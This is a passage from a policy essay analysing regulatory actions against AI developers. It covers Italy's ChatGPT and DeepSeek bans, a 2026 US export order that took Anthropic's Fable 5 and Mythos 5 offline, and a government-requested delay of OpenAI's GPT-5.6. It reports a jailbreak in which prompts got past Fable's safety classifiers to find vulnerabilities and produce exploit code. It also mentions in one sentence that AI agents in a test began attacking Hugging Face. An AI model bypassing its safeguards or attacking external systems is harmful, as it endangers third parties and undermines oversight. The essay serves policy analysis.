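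The Garante replied that it had punished only violations that were complete before that date, and had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. Under that opinion, when a company sets up its first European base during a case, "any pending proceeding" moves to the authority there. The judge added that officials should be able to tell who is in charge of a case without first deciding what kind of violation occurred.

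*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the website of the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, objects that the court never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. It warns that no authority may now be able to punish such conduct. The Board's wording did support the judge's decision, and a simple rule has its advantages. But if the commentary is right about Ireland, a foreign developer could launch first, open a European office once an investigation is under way, and escape punishment for what it did at launch.

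In March 2026 the Garante said it needed to see the court's reasons before considering an appeal, and it is not publicly clear whether it has since appealed.

While the block lasted, OpenAI lost Italian users every day and had reason to settle quickly. During the lawsuit over the fine, OpenAI kept its users and, apart from the cost of the guarantee, its money, so it could wait. An immediate order is therefore far more effective than a fine, but it is also more dangerous if officials are mistaken, because a company may lose weeks of business before a judge looks at the evidence.

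The judgment does not rule out such orders. The judge noted that the GDPR allows any national authority concerned to take provisional measures in an emergency, even when another country's authority leads the case. Italy could therefore still block ChatGPT temporarily if it had urgent grounds, but Ireland would make the final decision.

### DeepSeek's answer

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. Its press release, *IA* (2025), cited a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. DeepSeek had 20 days to reply, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*.

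DeepSeek wrote that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer wholly insufficient (Garante privacy, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), rejects the claim about the GDPR. The law covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, and officials had found that people in Italy could use DeepSeek's website. The Garante then listed the violations. DeepSeek had not answered its main questions and had no legal representative in the EU. Its privacy policy existed only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of data. The company also stored users'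 data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires.

The legal reasoning on jurisdiction is strong. The GDPR's rule on foreign companies would have little effect if a company could avoid it by declaring that it had not entered a market while still serving people there. DeepSeek might rely on the OpenAI judgment, which cites earlier rulings that tied the Garante's powers to a company's presence in Italy. But the same judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case against OpenAI before Ireland recognised the company's European base, so that argument would probably fail.

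On the day of the order against DeepSeek, officials found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and people who had already registered could log in. New registrations were limited, but DeepSeek blamed this on cyberattacks. The company had removed the app before the order, so the Garante's questions may have had more effect than its ban.

Violating the order can lead to criminal penalties and fines, but DeepSeek's offices are in China, where Italian officials would struggle to collect money or prosecute anyone. They might have had more success with app stores or internet providers that do business in Italy, but the order binds only the two DeepSeek companies. The order also doesn't stop people in Italy from running DeepSeek's published models on their own computers, although doing so sends no data to China.

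In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum said that the ban was still in place and that DeepSeek was "effectively excluded from the Italian market". The second claim is hard to check because the Forum gave no figures on how many people in Italy still used the website.

### Why OpenAI complied and DeepSeek did not

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI wanted to be in Italy and knew how to get back in, while DeepSeek said that it did not want to be there and received no list of conditions. A company that has already lost access to a market will comply if:

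*cost of complying < value of the market × probability that complying restores access*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a market is worth €10 million to a developer and the changes would cost €2 million. The developer will comply only if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the authority will then lift the restriction. If the order is vague, the developer may fear that officials will keep finding new faults, and put the chance at 10 percent. A published list of conditions could raise that estimate to 90 percent without making the order harsher. But if the market is worth only €1 million to the developer, the changes would cost more than it could gain, even if it were certain to be let back in.

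The order of events suggests that each company's response depended first on its interest in the Italian market. OpenAI offered to cooperate before the Garante set any conditions, so the conditions did not prompt the offer. OpenAI learned from them which changes would be enough, and it made those changes in only 17 days. Before the Garante issued any order, DeepSeek had already said it was not interested in the market. Conditions might not have changed its position, but the Garante never set any. The Garante called the restriction "definitive", although its investigation had only just begun.

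Size does not explain the difference very well. OpenAI was the better-known company, but by its own account it earned little in Italy. It probably cared more about the rest of Europe, where authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany were opening their own investigations. DeepSeek faced a similar threat, since about a dozen European authorities have investigated it, but it is not known to have made Italy a comparable offer.

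A legal presence in the EU was not necessary either. OpenAI complied in April 2023, ten months before Ireland recognised its European base. Its new Irish subsidiary does suggest that it was planning a future in Europe, but only in the sense that it wanted the market. Once Ireland recognised the base, OpenAI's presence weakened Italy's position, because the Garante was no longer in charge of the case.

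Ease of compliance is a more serious alternative explanation. OpenAI could meet the Garante's conditions with new web pages and legal texts. DeepSeek could have translated its privacy policy and appointed a representative just as easily, but changing where and how it stored users' data would have been harder. If the Garante had told OpenAI to retrain its models without Italians' data, OpenAI might well have stayed out of Italy too. Two cases are too few to distinguish this explanation from the first.

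Two Irish cases that the Cross-Border Data Forum describes give the first explanation some support. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024, the authority asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both companies had large European businesses to protect. Meta's case also suggests that a published list is not essential if officials keep talking to the company and it can learn what would satisfy them.

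### From personal data to dangerous capabilities

Both Italian cases concerned personal data in one country. OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT everywhere else during the ban, and the conditions did not require it to stop training or testing new models. The ban is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would comply with an order that delayed its most important model.

Conditions for release would also be harder to write for a dangerous capability. An official can see whether a website has an age gate, but a developer told to make its model "safe" could not be sure when it had complied. The supervisor would have to specify something it can test, such as a particular safeguard or a set of attacks the model must withstand, and accept that a model might pass and still be dangerous.

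Blocking ChatGPT in Italy reduces the data OpenAI collects from Italians. A national block protects people less well against harms such as cyberattacks, because somebody in another country could still use the blocked model to attack an Italian hospital. The AI Act's power to withdraw a model from the whole EU market would cover more users but would not stop attacks from outside the EU.

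## The US order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without an export licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Because Anthropic controls access to the models, they went offline worldwide within hours. Unlike the Italian blocks, this order concerned a dangerous capability. The department withdrew it 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised to work more closely with the government.

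### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too strong for a broad release, so it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The public got Fable 5, which has separate AI filters, called classifiers, that block what look like requests for help with hacking. Both models came out on 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

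Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government, UK AISI and private testers had also helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the testing totalled thousands of hours and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

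Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review, says they had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly revoked the company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that Anthropic had withheld the name. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency still wanted export controls, but others in the administration thought this too drastic. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China could have used such access to copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

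On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon was responding to officials' request for feedback, according to a Politico account relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

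### The request that Anthropic refused

Before issuing the order, officials spent much of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, a senior official said that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them and imposed the controls as a last resort.

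Anthropic described a much shorter negotiation. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Amodei took part in three calls with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that they had misunderstood the problem, because the technique was narrow and did not unlock the model's most dangerous abilities. Officials also complained that they could not reach him at first because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false".

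Both sides agree that officials made a request, that Anthropic kept the models online and that the order followed the same day. They disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to offer something less than withdrawal. Sacks describes a choice between a repair and a withdrawal. But if Anthropic's source is right that the deadline was 90 minutes, the company could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in time, and taking the models down was the only practical way to comply.

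This made the request easy to refuse, because complying would have cost Anthropic almost as much as the order. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing the models voluntarily would have cost it $90 million and an order $100 million. By the same calculation as for a bank, Anthropic would have complied only if it thought the chance of an order was above 90 percent. The person close to the company says officials first threatened export controls that same day. Blocking the reported technique within a week would have cost far less, so even a modest threat could have made a request to do that worth accepting.

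Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic before the launch that Fable would be the first test of the June executive order on voluntary reviews. Officials also objected that the technical experts they asked for on Friday morning did not reach Washington until Sunday night, although Anthropic says its senior technical staff met officials by video throughout the weekend.

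### How a rule about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a specified item. The department fairly often uses these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are sent privately and take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation would need.

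Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. The rule does not count US citizens or permanent residents as foreign. Lutnick's letter used this idea to require a licence for every other user of Fable or Mythos, including engineers in Canada, visiting researchers in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

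Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries, according to Axios, but it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, the company cut off everyone's access to both models by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed online.

The department partly corrected this in a second letter on 26 June. Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5.

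On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic talked to the government about access for its other partners.

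### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

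The regulation fits the department's order poorly, because it concerns particular countries and the order covered foreigners from everywhere, including close allies. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that the letter identified no military-intelligence use the models would enable. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground.

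A more basic difficulty is that exporting technology normally means handing over a product, a design or source code, while a Fable user types a question and receives an answer but never gets the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

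The department could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a rival can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make an answer from Fable a controlled release.

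Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another way to justify the order. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled. This avoids the problem with access, since the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, and he did not specify which answers or controlled items he meant. To justify a ban on every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

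An order limited to the weights would have been the easiest to defend, since they are clearly technology. But it would have achieved little, because ordinary users never receive the weights. The people most affected would have been Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who could repair the safeguards.

Rozenshtein calls the government's legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with Fable as a release of technology. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which powers Lutnick was using. The government's case looked weaker once the text was public, because the military-intelligence rule did not match a ban on all foreigners.

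### What the jailbreak proved

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

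If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

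The government described the risk very differently. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains why even a modest demonstration might have worried officials. Anthropic had itself decided that the model was too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards. If people could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable would be about as dangerous as Mythos.

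This is the best argument for the order, but it depends on how far the bypass went. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak may unlock only those probably harmless requests, and Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in that category. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it would be hard to argue that the original safeguards were inadequate.

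But Anthropic is the source for both CAISI's opinion and the model comparisons, and it had a lot of money at stake. Its first statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, while its 30 June account mentioned the exploit code. Its tests are good evidence of what the Amazon researchers had obtained, but they cannot show what a skilled attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further.

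Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval.

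Kessler's answer leaves it unclear what officials had evaluated. They had worried about the spread of Mythos for weeks, and the government had tested Fable before its release, so they had some background by 11 June. But the jailbreak was new, and Lutnick sent his letter less than a day after Amazon's call. A formal review would have taken longer, but it could have forced somebody to check whether other models could do the same thing. Outsiders have little chance of checking now. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials reportedly told CAISI shortly before the Fable release to stop publishing its evaluations.

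### What Anthropic gave in return

Officials told the Washington Post in June that before they would lift the controls, Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received Mythos and strengthen Fable against jailbreaks. When Anthropic announced the models' return, it described its response to the second demand in some detail but did not say whether it had met the first.

Anthropic's engineers worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable's user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for these false alarms, so it is difficult to weigh them against the benefit. The benefit may be small, since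 an attacker could take the same task to another model. The 99 percent figure also does not measure how well Fable resists other jailbreaks.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Officials will be able to test models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
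- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards. It will also send them its reports on threats before publication.
- **Joint research.** Dedicated teams at Anthropic will work on shared priorities, and the company will provide computing power for government testing and research.
- **Common standards.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

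The law firm Steptoe describes the models' return as conditional on Anthropic's promises. Anthropic describes the commitments as a mix of new proposals and work it had done with the government for nearly two years. The order probably sped up this cooperation, but it is hard to say how much of it was new. Anthropic also seems to keep some discretion, for instance over which models "materially advance" a capability. The fourth commitment also depends on competitors.

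A more useful result may be a common scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Officials might have disagreed, but a shared scale would have given both sides something more specific to discuss on 12 June than how seriously Anthropic was taking the matter.

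### Was the order justified?

Users lost access within five hours of the letter, and the repaired model was back in less than three weeks. The EU AI Office, by comparison, took almost four months to send its detailed questions about the summer's incidents. If Fable's safeguards had really been failing, the order's speed could have prevented serious attacks. Anthropic also had strong reasons to settle, because it was losing business everywhere and had filed confidentially on 1 June for a stock-market listing. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing.

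Speed also made a mistake more damaging. Lutnick did not give specific reasons in his letter, and Anthropic said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company had to work out which report had prompted the order. Secrecy does not explain the omission very well, because officials could have given Anthropic the evidence in confidence. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that no rules described who could switch off such a model or on what evidence. Only ten days earlier, the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

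The order was also poorly targeted. A jailbreak affects what a model will do for any user, whereas export controls restrict who may receive it. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a Canadian programmer. It also interrupted the defensive work that Mythos 5 was meant to support. A more precise order could have required Anthropic to block certain security requests from all users until it had a better classifier. Export law is an awkward way to impose such a measure because its basic requirement is that a company obtain a licence.

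The order's breadth also caused problems outside Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) notes that the administration had been encouraging allies to buy American AI systems through a special export programme. The order gave foreign companies reason to wonder whether such a system might stop working overnight. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said Fable had received the "death penalty" for a speeding ticket. He was the first signatory of an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision.

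Whether the government treated Anthropic unfairly depends on which of its reasons was decisive. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos and so were not a comparable threat. That distinction makes sense if the government was concerned about the full ability of the model behind Fable's filters. It makes less sense if the concern was the Amazon demonstration, since models that remained on sale could reproduce it. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected that the administration was punishing the company. Sacks denied any connection. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its new models after a government request, without an order.

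Private letters make this suspicion hard to dispel. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Published criteria would have let other developers see whether their own models were at risk, and would have let Anthropic show that it had met the standard or that a competitor had not.

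The order may have its largest effect on developers other than Anthropic. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Developers who doubted that officials would withdraw a leading model now have much less reason to, so they will take future requests more seriously. But they know that the government has yet to defend this use of export law in court.

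### The lawsuit that Legion dropped

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers did sue. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed its case in Washington on 23 June. Legion used Fable to build its products, and the order had cut off its software developers in Canada from the model. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

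Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary ruling to stop the government from enforcing it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do to OpenAI or another company what it had done to Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

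The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had then voluntarily dropped its claims. The court therefore did not decide whether using a model remotely is an export. A developer that receives a similar letter could raise the same objections, but while its model is offline it would have the same reason as Anthropic to settle first.

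## The US request that delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed. It gave the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public on 9 July. The White House denies that OpenAI needed permission for the public release, although several news outlets reported that the government had given permission.

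### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. He gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary way for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Defense was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. The three departments had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department.

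The same departments had to build a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chose to take part could then:

- ask the government whether a model under development was covered;
- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
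- work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the first release to partners, so the public might wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it. David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a launch, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also said the review was meant for models with a real jump in hacking ability, not for every new version.

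Trump set no criteria for choosing the trusted partners (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

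Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Under section 3(c) of the final text, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so officials can't cite the voluntary review as a legal basis for licensing. However, section 5(a) expressly preserves their powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody rights to enforce in court. A developer that thought the voluntary review had become compulsory would have to sue under some other law.

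### Thirteen days with about twenty customers

The departments had not yet designed the review when GPT-5.6 was ready. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline, and had let them preview the model's capabilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. On 24 June Sam Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release. Neither has statutory power over AI developers, so they are supervisors only in a loose sense. According to Axios, the US government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

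A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support this. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with an early version of Mythos on a test of exploiting software flaws. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety policy.

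OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly. It wrote that it was phasing the release partly because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), it planned to have human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks before the full launch. OpenAI might therefore have waited for some of the 13 days even without the government's request. But it said that it was starting with so few partners because the government had asked it to, and Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred approach.

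Accounts differ on how the list of customers worked. The government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI described a milder process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. The difference is small if officials never objected to a name, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

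CAISI tested the model during these two weeks while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. Altman later named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials involved. In an interview that Quartz summarised, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. He did not list the concerns, so it is hard to judge whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

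The request also covered only a small part of what could go wrong. Two days after the public launch, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests began attacking Hugging Face, which a list of approved customers could not have prevented.

### Did the government approve the release?

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the date that night. A White House official disputed this description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Any testing or meetings were voluntary. Two days later, Quartz still reported that the administration had approved the release.

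The White House is right that no statute required OpenAI to wait. Still, officials asked for a limit, commented on the customers and tested the model, and OpenAI lifted the limit after they had finished. Lutnick had reportedly wanted the relevant agencies to approve the model before OpenAI released it more widely. The administration also had a reason to avoid the word "approval", because Trump had just disclaimed any licensing requirement.

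OpenAI took a position between the two. It called the limited preview a response to a request, and said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps good tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It accepted the limit as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI evidently thought that launching against the government's wishes might have reduced or delayed its access to customers.

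This is why critics described the arrangement as licensing under another name. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". "Licensing" fairly describes how a developer might have experienced those two weeks, but it goes too far if it implies that OpenAI would have broken the law by launching early.

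### The two June interventions compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| What officials did | Required an export licence for foreign users | Asked for a limited release |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Main concern | A reported jailbreak | The model's hacking abilities |
| Effect | Both models offline for everyone at first | About 20 organisations had access |
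| Duration | 18 days until officials withdrew the order | 13 days until public release |
| Legal form | A letter citing two legal grounds | No known legal act |
| Court challenge | A customer sued, then dropped the case | None known |

The request looks better in almost every respect. It was shorter, took nothing away from existing users, and left the model with organisations that could test it. Yet OpenAI made its decision after watching a competitor lose its two best models worldwide. The Next Web argued of the voluntary order of 2 June that this precedent "gave it teeth". A two-week delay was a small loss compared with even a modest chance of a shutdown, and the same calculation explains why banks obey mere findings. Nobody outside OpenAI can know how it would have answered the same request in May.

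OpenAI may have had reasons to agree other than fear of an order. On the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Refusing voluntary testing three weeks later would have been embarrassing. OpenAI was also reportedly considering giving the government a 5 percent stake, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* noted, and Altman confirmed in July that talks about a stake were continuing. A company in such talks has an interest in staying on good terms with the government.

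The delay also hurt OpenAI less than it might have at another time. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July, so OpenAI's closest rival could not sell its best public model either for the first five days of the limited preview.

Anthropic had refused a request that, by its own account, gave it 90 minutes to take both models offline. The request to OpenAI let it launch with some customers, keep talking and expect a full release within weeks. These terms would have been much easier to accept even if the Anthropic order had never happened. The companies' relations with the administration also differed, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the milder terms from the effect of the threat of an order, but I expect both mattered.

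### What an informal request lacks

Officials published no reasons for the request. The only public explanation, that the model was "Mythos-like", came from an unnamed source, so another developer could not tell whether its next model would prompt a similar request. A legal order can still lack good reasons, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed. But Lutnick had to name his legal grounds, and once the letter was public, lawyers could explain what they thought was wrong with it.

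The request has no public text either. If someone later suspects that officials kept a customer off the list as a favour to a competitor, investigators will have to rely on memos and people's memories of phone calls.

The request had no announced end date. Altman hoped for a full release a "couple of weeks later", and it did come about then, but nothing obliged officials to finish by that time. The 30-day limit in the executive order did not apply, because it was for a review that did not yet exist.

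The request would have been difficult to appeal. OpenAI could refuse it, but there was no government decision for it to challenge. A customer left off the list was in a worse position, since the government could answer that OpenAI had made the choice. The Constitution limits how hard officials may press a private company, but a claimant would first have to prove that officials had applied pressure.

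These gaps affected OpenAI least because its staff could meet officials and ask about their concerns. Smaller developers, excluded customers and the public had no such access.

### The case for asking

Supporters of informal requests can reply that this one worked quickly and did little damage. Officials did not have to find a statute that covered the problem, and they avoided the crude distinction between Americans and foreigners that export law had required two weeks earlier. They could give more customers access as testing continued. When they were satisfied, OpenAI launched the model, whereas Lutnick had needed a second letter to correct the Anthropic order and a third to withdraw it.

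Narrowness is the strongest argument for a request. Speed is a weaker one, because the order against Anthropic took less than a day. A request is faster than a legal procedure with notice, evidence and a hearing, but officials had skipped most of that procedure for Anthropic too. Requests are also easy to reverse, but because officials don't have to sign anything, they never have to justify keeping a restriction in place.

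Most of the missing safeguards would not have taken much time. Officials could have sent OpenAI a one-page letter with the concern, the requested limit and an end date, and published it after the launch with any sensitive details removed. OpenAI would still have been free to refuse, and outsiders could have checked afterwards whether the request made sense.

### What became of the voluntary review

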